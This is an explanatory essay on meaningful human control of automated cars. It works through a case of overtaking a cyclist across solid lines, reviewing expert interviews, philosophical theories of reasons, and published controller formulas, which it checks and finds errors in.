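A car that knew what its driver wanted would still have to weigh that against what other people want. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) examines this conflict through a case adapted from real video footage. An automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but solid double lines forbid vehicles to cross into it. The car can stay behind the cyclist or pass, as many human drivers would.

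The car cannot satisfy the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker all at once. The passenger wants to pass the cyclist so that she arrives on time. The cyclist wants the car to keep a safe distance, and the policymaker wants everyone to stay in their own lane for safety.

| What the car does | Passenger arrives on time | Cyclist has a safe distance | Everyone stays in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
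| Stays behind the cyclist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passes within its own lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Passes in the opposite lane | Yes | Yes | No |

Following the cyclist at half speed for two minutes delays the passenger by only one minute, so she has less at stake than she may feel. Passing him is also riskier than the empty lane makes it look. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and has to gain 36 metres on the cyclist to pass him with a sensible margin. That takes about five seconds, during which the car and an oncoming car at the same speed would each cover 72 metres. The road must therefore be clear for at least 144 metres, and road authorities often paint solid lines where drivers can't see that far.

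### What the experts said

Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. All but one worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The experts' fields ranged from motion planning to ethics, and one specialised in law.

Before showing the clip, the researchers asked what an automated car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter. They sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons and linked each category to the people it concerned.

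| Category | Something an expert wanted | Whose reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory compliance | Follow the traffic rules | Lawmakers |
| Social legitimacy | Drive courteously and without seeming to threaten anyone | Road users |
| Environmental responsibility | Keep traffic flowing smoothly to save fuel | Designers |
| Fairness and equality | Treat everyone on the road equally | The public, road users |
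| Efficiency and trip optimisation | Respect a passenger's wish to arrive sooner | Designers, occupants |
| User and public acceptance | Drive in a way that passengers find acceptable | Occupants |
| Cultural and norm adaptation | Give way as local people do | Road users |
| Risk minimisation and safety assurance | Leave extra room where something blocks the view | Road users |
| Human interaction management | Communicate openly with people nearby | Designers, the public |
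| Comfort and user experience | Avoid harsh braking | Occupants |
| Continuous vehicle control | Keep monitoring the road, even on easy stretches | Designers |
| Control transition | Warn the driver in good time before handing back the wheel | Designers, occupants |
| Driver and system vigilance | Don't depend on the driver staying alert | Designers, occupants |

Five of these categories (environmental responsibility, user and public acceptance, and the last three) come from one expert each, so the list shows the range of reasons a designer might consider, not how many people hold them. The last three also look more like things the car must do than reasons for doing them.

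After the clip, the researchers asked the experts what everyone would do next and why. Most predicted what would happen, and some added what the car ought to do. At least six said it should overtake, though this count is a little uncertain because the paper elsewhere describes one of them as favouring strict rule-following on principle. Only the legal specialist said it should stay behind. Five others expected the human to take the wheel and pass. One of them said that waiting behind a cyclist with the opposite lane empty would seem "stupid" to human drivers.

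The six considered more than the passenger's meeting. They argued that a car driving slowly behind a cyclist disrupts traffic, which could increase risk and emissions. Some thought the cyclist might find a car close behind him stressful. The experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist cited the law and the danger of overtaking, so both groups were concerned about safety.

Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. When strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should take the practical option, provided it remains fully safe. Obeying the law is still the default, and departures from it need a justification and tight limits.

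These guidelines don't settle the case. Passing a cyclist always adds some risk, and one expert pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move. Someone still has to decide how much risk counts as safe, and the six experts and the lawyer disagree about that. In the study, the experts spoke for cyclists and lawmakers, none of whom took part.

### From turning the wheel to the values of society

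A controller can make little use of thirteen categories unless it has a way to order them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) had already proposed one in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, starting from Michon's strategic, tactical and operational levels of driving. They read Michon as implying that someone controls a car to the extent that it responds to her plans, manoeuvres or operations, which they find too undemanding. On that reading, a passenger who only named a destination would count as in control of a process she doesn't understand. A computer could also count as in control, although only people can bear responsibility.

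For something stronger, they turned to the philosophy of action, which studies how reasons explain what people do. Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished three kinds of intention: doing something intentionally, such as opening a door on purpose; acting with a further intention, such as entering a flat to steal; and intending to do something later, such as going to the cinema tonight. Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future usually belong to larger plans, which people don't constantly reconsider and which limit what else they can consistently intend. Alfred Mele called intentions for the present *proximal* and those for later *distal*. Joseph Raz argued that rules and norms are reasons for action too, since they coordinate behaviour much as plans do.

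Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine these ideas in a *proximity scale*, which orders reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. For the passenger behind the cyclist, it might look like this, from the nearest reason to the most distant:

| Reason | Who typically holds it | Michon's level |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left now | Driver | Operational |
| Overtake the cyclist | Driver | Tactical |
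| Be at the office by nine | Driver | Strategic |
| Keep vehicles on their own side of the line | Lawmaker | None |
| Let people travel without getting hurt | Society | None |

Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the act. Distant reasons take effect through nearer ones, as a plan to reach the office does through each turn of the wheel. Only its place in this order makes a reason near or distant. When someone on Earth steers a rover away from a crater on Mars, her intention is as near as an intention can be, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later.

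The scale adds the last two rows to Michon's model, which describes a driver and her vehicle. The scale also includes people who never touch the controls. If engineers design a car to respond to the law, lawmakers share in controlling it.

#### A car that obeyed and crashed

In 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, drove into a lorry crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. The sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Tesla argued that the driver hadn't been monitoring the car properly and had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

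Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded very well to the driver's near reasons. It would have stopped if he had braked in time, and it steered when he chose to leave the steering to it. But it failed to respond to a more distant reason, his wish to arrive alive. It couldn't detect the lorry. It also couldn't detect that he was in no position to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings.

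On this view, giving people more to do doesn't necessarily give them more control. A car with better automation could have served the driver's wish to arrive safely, which would have given him more meaningful control without requiring him to do more.

#### Two rules for a conflict

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate how a designer might use the scale with two rules:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one.
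2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the nearest.

In one hypothetical example, a woman called Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. Her car lets her, until it detects a wreck in her lane and swerves around it. Her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. Her neighbour John reaches the same wreck with his automation switched on. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it and tries to accelerate away. His car disconnects the pedals and steering wheel, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest.

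In the cyclist case, the wish to overtake conflicts with the more distant traffic rule, so the car stays behind. If a child ran out in front of it, the traffic rule would conflict with the still more distant aim of keeping people alive, and the car could swerve across the line. Both results are sensible, but they depend on what someone decides safety requires. An expert who thinks crawling behind cyclists makes the road less safe could use the same two rules to justify overtaking, because safety is more distant than the rule about the line.

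Distance is also a poor guide to importance. A driver's plan to save fuel over the year is more distant than her intention to brake hard for a dog, but it shouldn't stop her from braking. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't claim that distant reasons must always take priority. They say that their two rules favour safety and social regulation over individual freedom, that a designer could write different ones, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. The scale helps designers state such a policy, but they have to justify it on other grounds.

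A more practical worry is that a car would need to understand reasons before it could rank them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that tracking reasons is a task for the whole system, which includes people, roads and laws as well as the vehicle. John's car needs a rule about accidents and a way to detect them, and the people who wrote the rule can understand the reasons for it.

### Who should control which part of the traffic?

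When an automated car stays behind a cyclist, the drivers behind it may be surprised, because they expected it to pull out. Such misunderstandings are likely wherever automated cars mix with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who can't easily tell what the cars will do. Some people may also take advantage of the cars, such as a pedestrian who steps out in front of one knowing that it always brakes.

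The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids discuss three ways to improve coordination, all of which have moral drawbacks. The most obvious is to make automated cars drive as people do. Such a car would cross the solid line wherever human drivers usually do. Others could predict it more easily, but its designers would in effect be repealing a democratically made traffic rule.

A second approach makes people behave more like automated cars, with speed limiters, alcohol locks or wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is in danger. This restricts people's freedom and is especially unfair to pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to share the road with automated cars. The remaining approach leaves difficult situations to the human driver, as the five experts expected. This makes it clearer who is accountable, but sudden handovers are dangerous and can leave the driver unfairly blamed.

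The Delft group responded by treating coordination as a question of who should control which part of the traffic system. A human driver who crosses a solid line to avoid a collision may have a good defence if she had no lawful alternative, the offence was proportionate to the danger, and she can explain herself afterwards. If a car crosses the line because the average driver does, it meets none of these conditions, and nobody with the authority to change the rule has changed it.

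In the cyclist case, this suggests that lawmakers should decide when a car may pass and designers should carry out that decision. One interviewed expert noted that British law already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist riding at under 10 miles per hour. A car that used this exception would be following the lawmaker's reason. The exception wouldn't cover a cyclist riding at 15 miles per hour, so the conflict remains, but someone with the right to settle it can now do so publicly.

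### A driver who wants to frighten the cyclist

The driver might want to pass the cyclist with a few centimetres to spare because she enjoys frightening people. A car that helps her follows her reason for passing but also does something wrong, and the tracking condition ought to explain why it is wrong.

Veluwenkamp (2022), a philosopher at Delft, argues that the condition doesn't specify whether a system must track motivating reasons or normative ones. On an influential account, a motivating reason is a mental state made up of a belief and a desire. On the dominant view, a normative reason is a fact. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. People can also get the facts right but be wrong about what those facts count in favour of, which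 is roughly the intimidating driver's mistake.

The proximity scale consists of intentions, plans, goals, norms and values, but Veluwenkamp objects that, strictly speaking, none of these is a reason. The scale also doesn't remove the ambiguity between motivating and normative reasons, since a person can have both kinds at any distance. She may intend to turn immediately and to do well in her job in the long run, and be mistaken about both.

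He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the condition from a theory of responsibility that explains why, for example, a drug addict may not be responsible for taking drugs. The addict acts on many motivating reasons, including an irresistible desire, but she can't respond to the good reasons she has to stop. If control consisted in acting on one's motives, she would have as much control as anyone. A theory of control over machines that relies on this account must therefore also be about normative reasons.

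Defenders of the proximity scale could reply that their two rules would stop the intimidating driver anyway, because the law against dangerous driving is more distant than her intention. But this works only if the law protects cyclists. If the lawmakers disliked cyclists as much as she does, no more distant intention would count against hers, and a car that tracked motives would run the cyclist off the road. On Veluwenkamp's version, this would still be wrong, because the danger to the cyclist counts against it whatever anyone thinks.

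His distinction also affects how to read the expert interviews. Suryana and colleagues adopt his definition and say they mean normative reasons. But after the clip, they asked the experts what people would do and what their reasons would be, which is a question about motives. When an expert says the driver will take over because she doesn't want to be late, that helps predict her behaviour but doesn't show that her hurry justifies crossing the line. The experts also volunteered a few answers about what the car *should* do, which are better evidence for a designer.

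#### Should the car refuse to go to the casino?

A car that tracked only normative reasons could be unbearable to use. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he plans to lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Refusal does seem right when a driver wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge.

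Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed one solution, the moral operational design domain, which is a set of explicit moral limits on a system's use. Designers could bar the car from driving on lawns except in an emergency, and from judging people's reasons for a trip.

Veluwenkamp's view can accommodate this if we separate the gambler's reasons from those that apply to the car. The gambler has no good reason to go to the casino, but there is a good reason for a car to let adults choose their own destinations, even when they choose badly. The car can therefore track normative reasons and still take him there. The fact that a driver wants something is often a normative reason for the car to do it, though not always a sufficient one, as the driver who wants to frighten the cyclist shows. A controller would still need information about what its driver wants, but would treat this as one of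 several relevant facts.

### Does a reason belong to anyone?

Veluwenkamp's second argument is that if tracking means tracking normative reasons, it may be unable to help show who is responsible when a car causes harm, which is something its defenders want it to do.

The argument relies on a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. An *agent-relative* reason refers essentially to the person who has it. If you should visit a woman in hospital because she is your mother, a stranger does not share that reason. An *agent-neutral* reason makes no such reference. If you should visit her because your visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, anyone whose visit could produce as much has the same reason. All moral reasons are agent-neutral in classical utilitarianism, which tells everyone to produce as much happiness as possible, and in many other versions of *consequentialism*, the family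 of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

The argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that part.

It follows that meaningful human control is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

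The third premise is the least obvious. Suppose the car stays behind the cyclist because passing would endanger him. On a utilitarian view, the danger to the cyclist is a reason for the passenger, the designer and the lawmaker alike, so knowing that the car responded to it doesn't single out any of them. If the car had responded to the passenger's *wish* to protect the cyclist, that would single her out, because a wish is a particular person's mental state. But the wish would be a motivating reason, which Veluwenkamp has already argued is the wrong kind.

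The conclusion matters because consequentialism is popular. Engineers who want a standard for cars would have to tell many moral philosophers, and many other people, that the standard is incompatible with their view of morality. Veluwenkamp describes three ways to avoid this.

The first is to accept that some reasons are agent-relative. Many people in the debate already write as if this were true, and everyday morality seems to support it. A driver who promised to be at a meeting has a reason to get there that the cyclist doesn't share. This position is respectable but disputed in ethics, and a framework for engineers shouldn't have to depend on its being right.

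The second option is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone. Defenders could then no longer rely on the theory of responsibility they started from and would need another justification. They would also have to explain why a car that helps intimidate a cyclist is under the right kind of control.

The third, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require only that the car respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible. This seems the best of the three because it matches how investigators work after a crash. They ask who designed the system, who approved it and who was supposed to supervise it, and they can answer without deciding whose reason the car was following.

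Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted to identify the people who hold each reason because this would show who controls the car, and the expert study links its 13 categories to designers, lawmakers and road users for a similar purpose. If tracking doesn't assign responsibility, those links no longer show who must answer for what the car does, though they may still help a designer decide whom to consult. On this view, a cyclist doesn't become one of the car's controllers just because the car respects his reasons. That is probably a good result, since few people would want to hold him responsible for the car.

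### When reasons don't settle the choice

A car might not be able to work out what to do even if it has the right kind of reasons and people agree on what they are. Kozlovski calls this *underdetermination*. It occurs when the reasons for two options show neither that one is better nor that both are equally good.

Raz's example is a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better than the other, but they are hardly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't. Raz thought that such choices were common, and that people usually have several options they could reasonably take but could also decline without being unreasonable.

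The lack of a common unit partly explains this. Nobody can measure justice in "justones", as Kozlovski puts it. People can still make some comparisons without a unit. For example, an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas. Close cases are harder. A passenger's time and a cyclist's sense of safety have no common unit. A learned reward function may put a value on both, such as ten seconds for a metre of room, but this describes how one driver behaves and doesn't show that the trade is fair.

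The experts' disagreement about the double lines doesn't prove that the case is underdetermined, because they made different assumptions about the local law and about whether a human could take over. Some of them might also change their minds if they knew the range of the car's sensors. But even experts who agreed on all the facts could reasonably differ over whether to delay the passenger by a minute for the cyclist's peace of mind.

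#### What this does to tracking

Kozlovski examines three proposals for achieving tracking and argues that none solves the problem. Tracking only normative reasons doesn't help, because these are often the reasons that fail to settle the choice. A moral operational design domain removes some options, but more than one may remain. The proximity scale could settle every conflict if each reason had a numerical value, but the designers would have to invent a unit of measurement that may not correspond to anything. He compares this to calculating the perfect response to a mutiny among unpaid soldiers, when history has examples of both negotiation and execution.

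This last criticism is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative position of reasons matters, so their two rules need only an order, not numbers. But an order settles conflicts by policy, and a designer can impose one even where the reasons don't support it. It also gives no answer when two reasons are equally distant. For example, the cyclist's safety and the safety of the drivers queuing behind the car are both values of society, so the scale doesn't rank one above the other.

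Defenders of tracking have a better reply, which starts from Raz's own observation. If several options are reasonable, a car that takes any of them has not acted against reason. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons, and a car does that if it rejects every option those reasons rule out, even if it doesn't find a single best one. The car behind the cyclist must not squeeze past him in its own lane, but it may be reasonable either to wait for a minute or to pass when that is safe and lawful.

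#### What it does to tracing

This reply leaves open who makes the remaining choice, which makes Kozlovski's problem more serious for the tracing condition. He distinguishes three senses in which a person can be responsible. She may deserve blame (*accountability*), she may be the one who can justify what happened (*answerability*), or the act may express her values (*attributability*).

Accountability is preserved fairly well, because it may be enough to know that the decision didn't rest on bad reasons. Answerability is harder to preserve. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana for dessert instead of a pear and gives the banana's creaminess as the reason. That is a reason to choose the banana, but the pear is sweet, and the program can't explain why creaminess should matter more than sweetness. This matters little for fruit, but a doctor whose software recommends giving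 an organ to one patient over another needs to explain the choice to the family of the patient who didn't get it.

The decision is also less attributable to the doctor if the software's designers set the trade-off, because it then expresses their values and not hers. She may hesitate to challenge the recommendation because it is reasonable and she can't show that another would have been better.

Kozlovski's argument here mostly concerns software that advises a person, who then decides. In an automated car, there may be no person making that decision. If the cyclist complains that a car passed him when it could have waited, the passenger can truthfully answer that she was late, but it was a designer, perhaps years earlier, who decided that a minute of the passenger's time was worth the cyclist's discomfort. To satisfy the tracing condition, that designer has to know that the reasons didn't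 settle her choice, and be ready to answer for it.

#### Ways to make the choice

Kozlovski describes three possible ways of dealing with underdetermined choices and leaves it to future research to develop them. They suit different people.

*Precisification* means choosing one of several acceptable definitions of a vague standard. For example, "safe to pass" could be defined as a gap of 1.5 metres and a clear view of 150 metres. The choice is partly arbitrary, since slightly different numbers would have been just as reasonable, but it is public, applies to everyone, and lets cyclists know what to expect. Lawmakers routinely make such choices, as with the British limit of 10 miles per hour. Precisification is a good solution where one person's convenience imposes a risk on another, provided that manufacturers don't choose the numbers alone.

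*Commitment* comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that when two options are "on a par", a person can commit herself to one and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it. This suits decisions that are the driver's own, such as whether to take the quick route or the one along the river. It doesn't suit the cyclist case, because the driver's commitment to being punctual can't commit the cyclist to being passed closely. It is also doubtful whether a controller could make such a commitment.

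The last possibility is for the system to *abstain* and leave the choice to a person. Software that advises a doctor can do this easily, although it would be of little use if it did so in every difficult case. Abstaining is harder for a moving car, because handing over the wheel may surprise a driver who isn't ready, and doing nothing means staying behind the cyclist, which is one of the options the car was supposed to choose between. Staying behind is usually a sensible default because the car can still pass later, but someone has to choose that default, and it favours the cyclist and the lawmaker over the passenger.

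A controller that scores each manoeuvre can hide all of this. One manoeuvre will nearly always score highest, even if only by a hundredth of a point, and the car will carry it out as firmly as if the reasons for it had been overwhelming. Engineers could at least record when the scores were close and who set the weights that decided the result.

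## How have human reasons been written as mathematics for a controller?

Before a controller can score a manoeuvre, an engineer has to write each reason as a formula that turns measurements into a number. Calvert and Mecacci did this in 2020 for their Level 4 car behind a weaving cyclist, and presented the result as a first quantifiable version of meaningful human control for traffic. In 2025, Calvert and other researchers at Delft published a different approach that scores whole trajectories by how well they suit a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist. Both sets of formulas are short enough to check by hand.

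### Control as a sum

The 2020 model has three main equations:

control = tracking + tracing

tracking = R_safe + R_dur

tracing = knowledge × capacity

R_safe and R_dur measure how well the car satisfies the model's two human reasons, safety and a short trip.

If the parts are added together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one car scores 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for travel time and zero for tracing, a total of 1.7. A second car scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, a total of 1.6. The first car is rated as more under control, although it fails tracing, one of the two conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require.

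Calvert and Mecacci add the two conditions, tracking and tracing, with equal weight. They say this choice is arbitrary and that they know of no evidence for or against it. They multiply knowledge by capacity because neither is useful without the other. The same argument seems to support multiplying tracking by tracing.

### Safety and travel time

The safety reason depends on how much room the car has on each side and how fast it is going:

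safety = [log(a₁ × w_cyc / v) + log(a₂ × w_line / v)] / b

Here w_cyc is the sideways gap to the cyclist in metres, w_line is the gap to the centre line, and v is the car's speed in metres per second. The constants a₁, a₂ and b adjust the formula's sensitivity. R_safe is the formula's result, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The logarithm makes the danger rise steeply when the car is very close to something and fall quickly with distance.

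The idea is sensible, but the formula doesn't work if taken literally. In the simulation, a₁ and a₂ are 1, b is 5 and the car's speed is 12 metres per second. If the car is 0.6 metres from both the cyclist and the centre line, each logarithm is log(0.6 / 12), or about −3. The result is −6 / 5 = −1.2, which counts as 0. At this speed, a logarithm is positive only when the gap is more than 12 metres, and the simulated lane has 1.2 metres to spare. R_safe would therefore always be 0, and under the model's overtaking rule, the car would never pull out. The simulated car did pull out, so the program presumably used a different formula, scale or set of constants.

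The travel-time reason has two parts. The first makes up 80% of it and shrinks as the time needed to get past the cyclist grows. The other 20% depends on how close the car is to the speed the driver wants:

speed part = 0.2 × (v₀ − |v − v₀|) / v₀

If the desired speed v₀ is 12 metres per second, a car travelling at that speed gets the full 0.2. A car moving at the cyclist's speed of 4 metres per second gets 0.07, as does a car moving at 20 metres per second.

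### Tracing without a person

With its sensitivity setting at 1, the formula for knowledge is

knowledge = 0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of cyclists the car has met so far. Knowledge is 0.4 at the first encounter, 0.94 at the tenth and almost 1 at the two-hundredth. Capacity depends on how the car's earlier attempts went:

capacity = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 2 × share of bad passes)

If one pass in ten has gone badly, capacity is 0.9. If they all have, it is 0.

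The tracing condition is meant to identify a person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Calvert and Mecacci's diagram of the condition includes a driver's training, experience and abilities, awareness of generally accepted values, and acceptance of moral and legal responsibility. The equations include only experience and ability, and use them to describe how much practice the car has had. They leave out moral awareness, which the model assumes is present.

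The knowledge score also rises with every encounter, however badly the car does, so a car that learned nothing from 200 cyclists would still end with a higher score than it started with.

Later work included people again. Calvert's *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) describes a "cascade model" that scores how far each person involved with an automated car can exert meaningful control. He credits the 2020 paper mainly for its classification of the parts of tracking and tracing, which he considers useful well beyond cars.

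### Waiting lowers the standard

The car overtakes when

2 × knowledge × capacity × R_safe > R_dur

The 2 only brings the two sides to a similar size. R_dur measures how well the driver's travel-time reason is satisfied. It falls while she waits, so a low value makes the car more likely to pull out.

Suppose knowledge times capacity is 0.8. If R_dur is 0.8, the car overtakes only when R_safe is above 0.5. Once waiting has brought R_dur down to 0.4, it overtakes when R_safe is above 0.25. The longer the driver has to wait, the lower the R_safe needed for the car to overtake. The fact that human drivers may well behave like this doesn't justify building it into a car.

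Calvert and Mecacci simulated 200 encounters, each lasting up to a minute. The cyclist rode half a metre from the kerb on average and swung from side to side by about 0.6 metres, with some random variation. To pass him, the car had to gain 12 metres while travelling 8 metres per second faster, which took 1.5 seconds. The program did not revise the decision to pass during that time. If the gap closed to zero, which would mean a collision unless the car took evasive action, the program recorded a bad experience and added one centimetre to the distance it aimed for in future.

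Bad experiences became rarer over the 200 encounters, and the control score rose. The car's speed hardly mattered, because the program always settled on the desired 12 metres per second and adjusted only the gap. It is unclear whether the car also became quicker at passing. It did according to the results section, but in the discussion an increase in travel time is described as an improvement, which is probably a slip.

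This shows that a program can use such scores to choose when to overtake, but it is weak evidence that the score measures control. Part of the rise follows directly from the formula for knowledge. Calvert and Mecacci also didn't compare the simulation with another method, because they thought a benchmark would be invalid for ethical aims that may be impossible to quantify. They chose the constants to keep the model stable and call them arbitrary but logical. They say such a score makes sense only as a comparison, for example between the same car now and earlier, so nobody could use a total to certify that a car is under meaningful human control.

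### Three people, three curves

The 2020 model has no lawmaker and includes the cyclist only as something to avoid hitting. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) wrote separate formulas for the driver, the cyclist and the lawmaker. They simulated the solid-line case from the expert interviews, with a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic.

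Each person has one reason and a satisfaction score between 0 and 1. The score stays at 1 up to a threshold and then decays exponentially.

| Person | Reason | Score is 1 while | Score after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Cars keep to their lane | The car is on its own side | exp(−0.2 × metres over the line) |
| Driver | No long delay | She hasn't yet followed the cyclist closely for too long | exp(−0.2 × seconds past her limit) |
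| Cyclist | Safety and comfort | The car keeps its distance | exp(−0.2 × metres too close) × exp(−0.2 × seconds followed too long) |

Five seconds after the driver reaches the limit of her patience, her score is exp(−0.2 × 5) = exp(−1), or about 0.37. After ten seconds it is 0.14. It returns to 1 when the car is no longer close to the cyclist.

Research on behaviour supports the direction of these curves. Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which drivers grew impatient as they waited, and in which cyclists sped up and rode with less space to the side when a car followed them for a long time. The research doesn't support the curves' steepness in the same way. All the curves use the same value, 0.2, although it applies to metres in some and seconds in others. As a result, one more second of impatience lowers the driver's score by 18%, the same percentage by which a car one metre closer lowers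 the cyclist's. The modellers treat 0.2 as a setting that others can change, but any setting still determines how much a second of the driver's impatience counts relative to a metre of the cyclist's space.

### An alarm at 0.7

A controller can use these scores without adding them together. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a supervisor that monitors each person's score while the car drives and triggers the planning of a new trajectory if any score falls below 0.7. Suryana's doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), gives the full details.

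The planner searches for the path with the lowest cost:

cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × roughness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × breaches of traffic rules

Normally w₄ is so large that the planner treats the opposite lane as almost impassable. When the alarm goes off, the planner can temporarily lower w₄ and look for paths that cross the line. A separate controller then steers the car along the chosen path.

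In the simulation, the cyclist considered a car within 8 metres too close and would tolerate it for 5 seconds. The driver would tolerate being within 12 metres of the cyclist for 10 seconds. Without the supervisor, the car followed the cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score stayed at 1, the cyclist's fluctuated and declined, and the driver's fell almost to 0. With the supervisor, the driver's score set off the alarm after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the opposite lane, passed the cyclist, returned, and reached its goal after 18 seconds.

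The driver saved 17 seconds. The cyclist's score dropped during the pass and recovered afterwards. With a distance threshold of 8 metres and a decay of 0.2, his score falls below the alarm level of 0.7 when the car comes within about 6.2 metres, and no car can stay that far away while passing him on an ordinary two-lane road. The dissertation's formal statement of the problem requires every score to stay above its threshold, which would rule out overtaking. In the simulation, a score below 0.7 only made the car start looking for an alternative.

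The scheme leaves the existing planner and controller largely unchanged, and it lets an engineer see whose score caused the change of plan. But an alarm doesn't identify a better trajectory. Suryana says that choosing between alternatives was beyond the scope of the work, and that the threshold doesn't capture judgements human drivers make, such as whether they can see far enough on a hilly road.

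(One printed version of the cyclist's safety formula in the dissertation has a sign the wrong way round, so that he becomes more satisfied the closer the car comes. A later chapter has it right.)

### Choosing between trajectories

To choose between alternatives, Suryana and colleagues combine the three scores into one:

S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Each F is one person's average satisfaction over the whole trajectory. Each w is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The full version also allows each person to have several reasons, each with its own weight.

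B is a *balance factor*, meant to prevent designers from ignoring anyone:

B = [1 − √(Σ(wᵢ − w\*)² / n) / √(n × w\*²)] × (smallest wᵢ / w\*)

Here n is the number of people and w\* is the ideal weight, which is one third when there are three people. B is 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when anyone's weight is 0.

Suppose the driver's weight is 0.6 and the other two are 0.2. The upper square root is 0.189 and the lower one is 0.577, so the bracket is 1 − 0.189 / 0.577 = 0.673. The smallest weight is 0.6 of the ideal, so B is 0.673 × 0.6, or about 0.40. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which is the result without dividing by the lower square root, so they probably used an earlier version of the formula. The 2026 dissertation repeats both the formula and the figure.

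The error doesn't affect the choice of trajectory, because B depends only on the weights and so multiplies every trajectory's score by the same amount. If B is 0.4, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.36 and 0.32, and the first trajectory still ranks higher. A new balance function can't alter the order as long as B is positive and doesn't depend on the trajectory, although Suryana and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants the car to obey the law strictly may have to change the balance function as well as the weights. When one person's weight is 0, every trajectory scores 0 and the method can't choose between them.

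If someone used the score to compare sets of weights, the balance factor would affect the comparison and could mislead them. If a designer gives the cyclist a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, B falls to 0.13. The interviewed experts agreed that safety comes first, and a designer who followed their advice in this way would get one of the lowest scores for balance.

### The closest pass wins

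Suryana and colleagues compared four trajectories: passing the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind him. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. They comment that, in this situation, passing with the smallest gap satisfies the tracking requirement better than staying behind. They add that the method makes the conflict visible and is not an endorsement of breaking traffic rules.

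A cyclist might take this as a reason to reject the method. The curves help explain the result. The table compares two invented passes at the moment the car is alongside him, using the 8-metre threshold from the supervision scheme. It leaves out the effects of time, which would be similar for both.

| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the cyclist | 1 metre | 2 metres |
| Distance over the line | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
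| Policymaker's score | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Driver's score | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclist's score | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The extra metre of room raises the cyclist's score by only 0.05, because an exponential curve is steep near its threshold and almost flat further down. He has already lost most of his score by the time the car is alongside, so the last metre barely changes it, even though that metre matters more for his safety than all the others. Even a gap of zero would score 0.20, though the planner separately avoids obstacles. The policymaker's curve is still near its steep end, so the same metre lowers that score by three times as much as it raises the cyclist's. The wide pass therefore scores higher overall only if the cyclist's weight is at least three times the policymaker's.

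A different curve would reverse the result without any change in the weights. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that some people, such as the police, may see crossing a solid line as either legal or illegal, with nothing in between. If any crossing scored 0, both passes would have the same policymaker score while they lasted, and the wide one would score higher overall because of the cyclist's extra 0.05.

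Averaging over time also understates how bad a close pass is for the cyclist. If his score is 0.25 for one second of a 20-second trajectory and 1 for the rest, his average is 0.96. If the trajectory lasts 40 seconds, the average rises to 0.98, although the pass is just as frightening. Suryana notes that the moments can be combined in other ways. Taking the worst moment instead would give 0.25 in both cases, which describes a near miss better.

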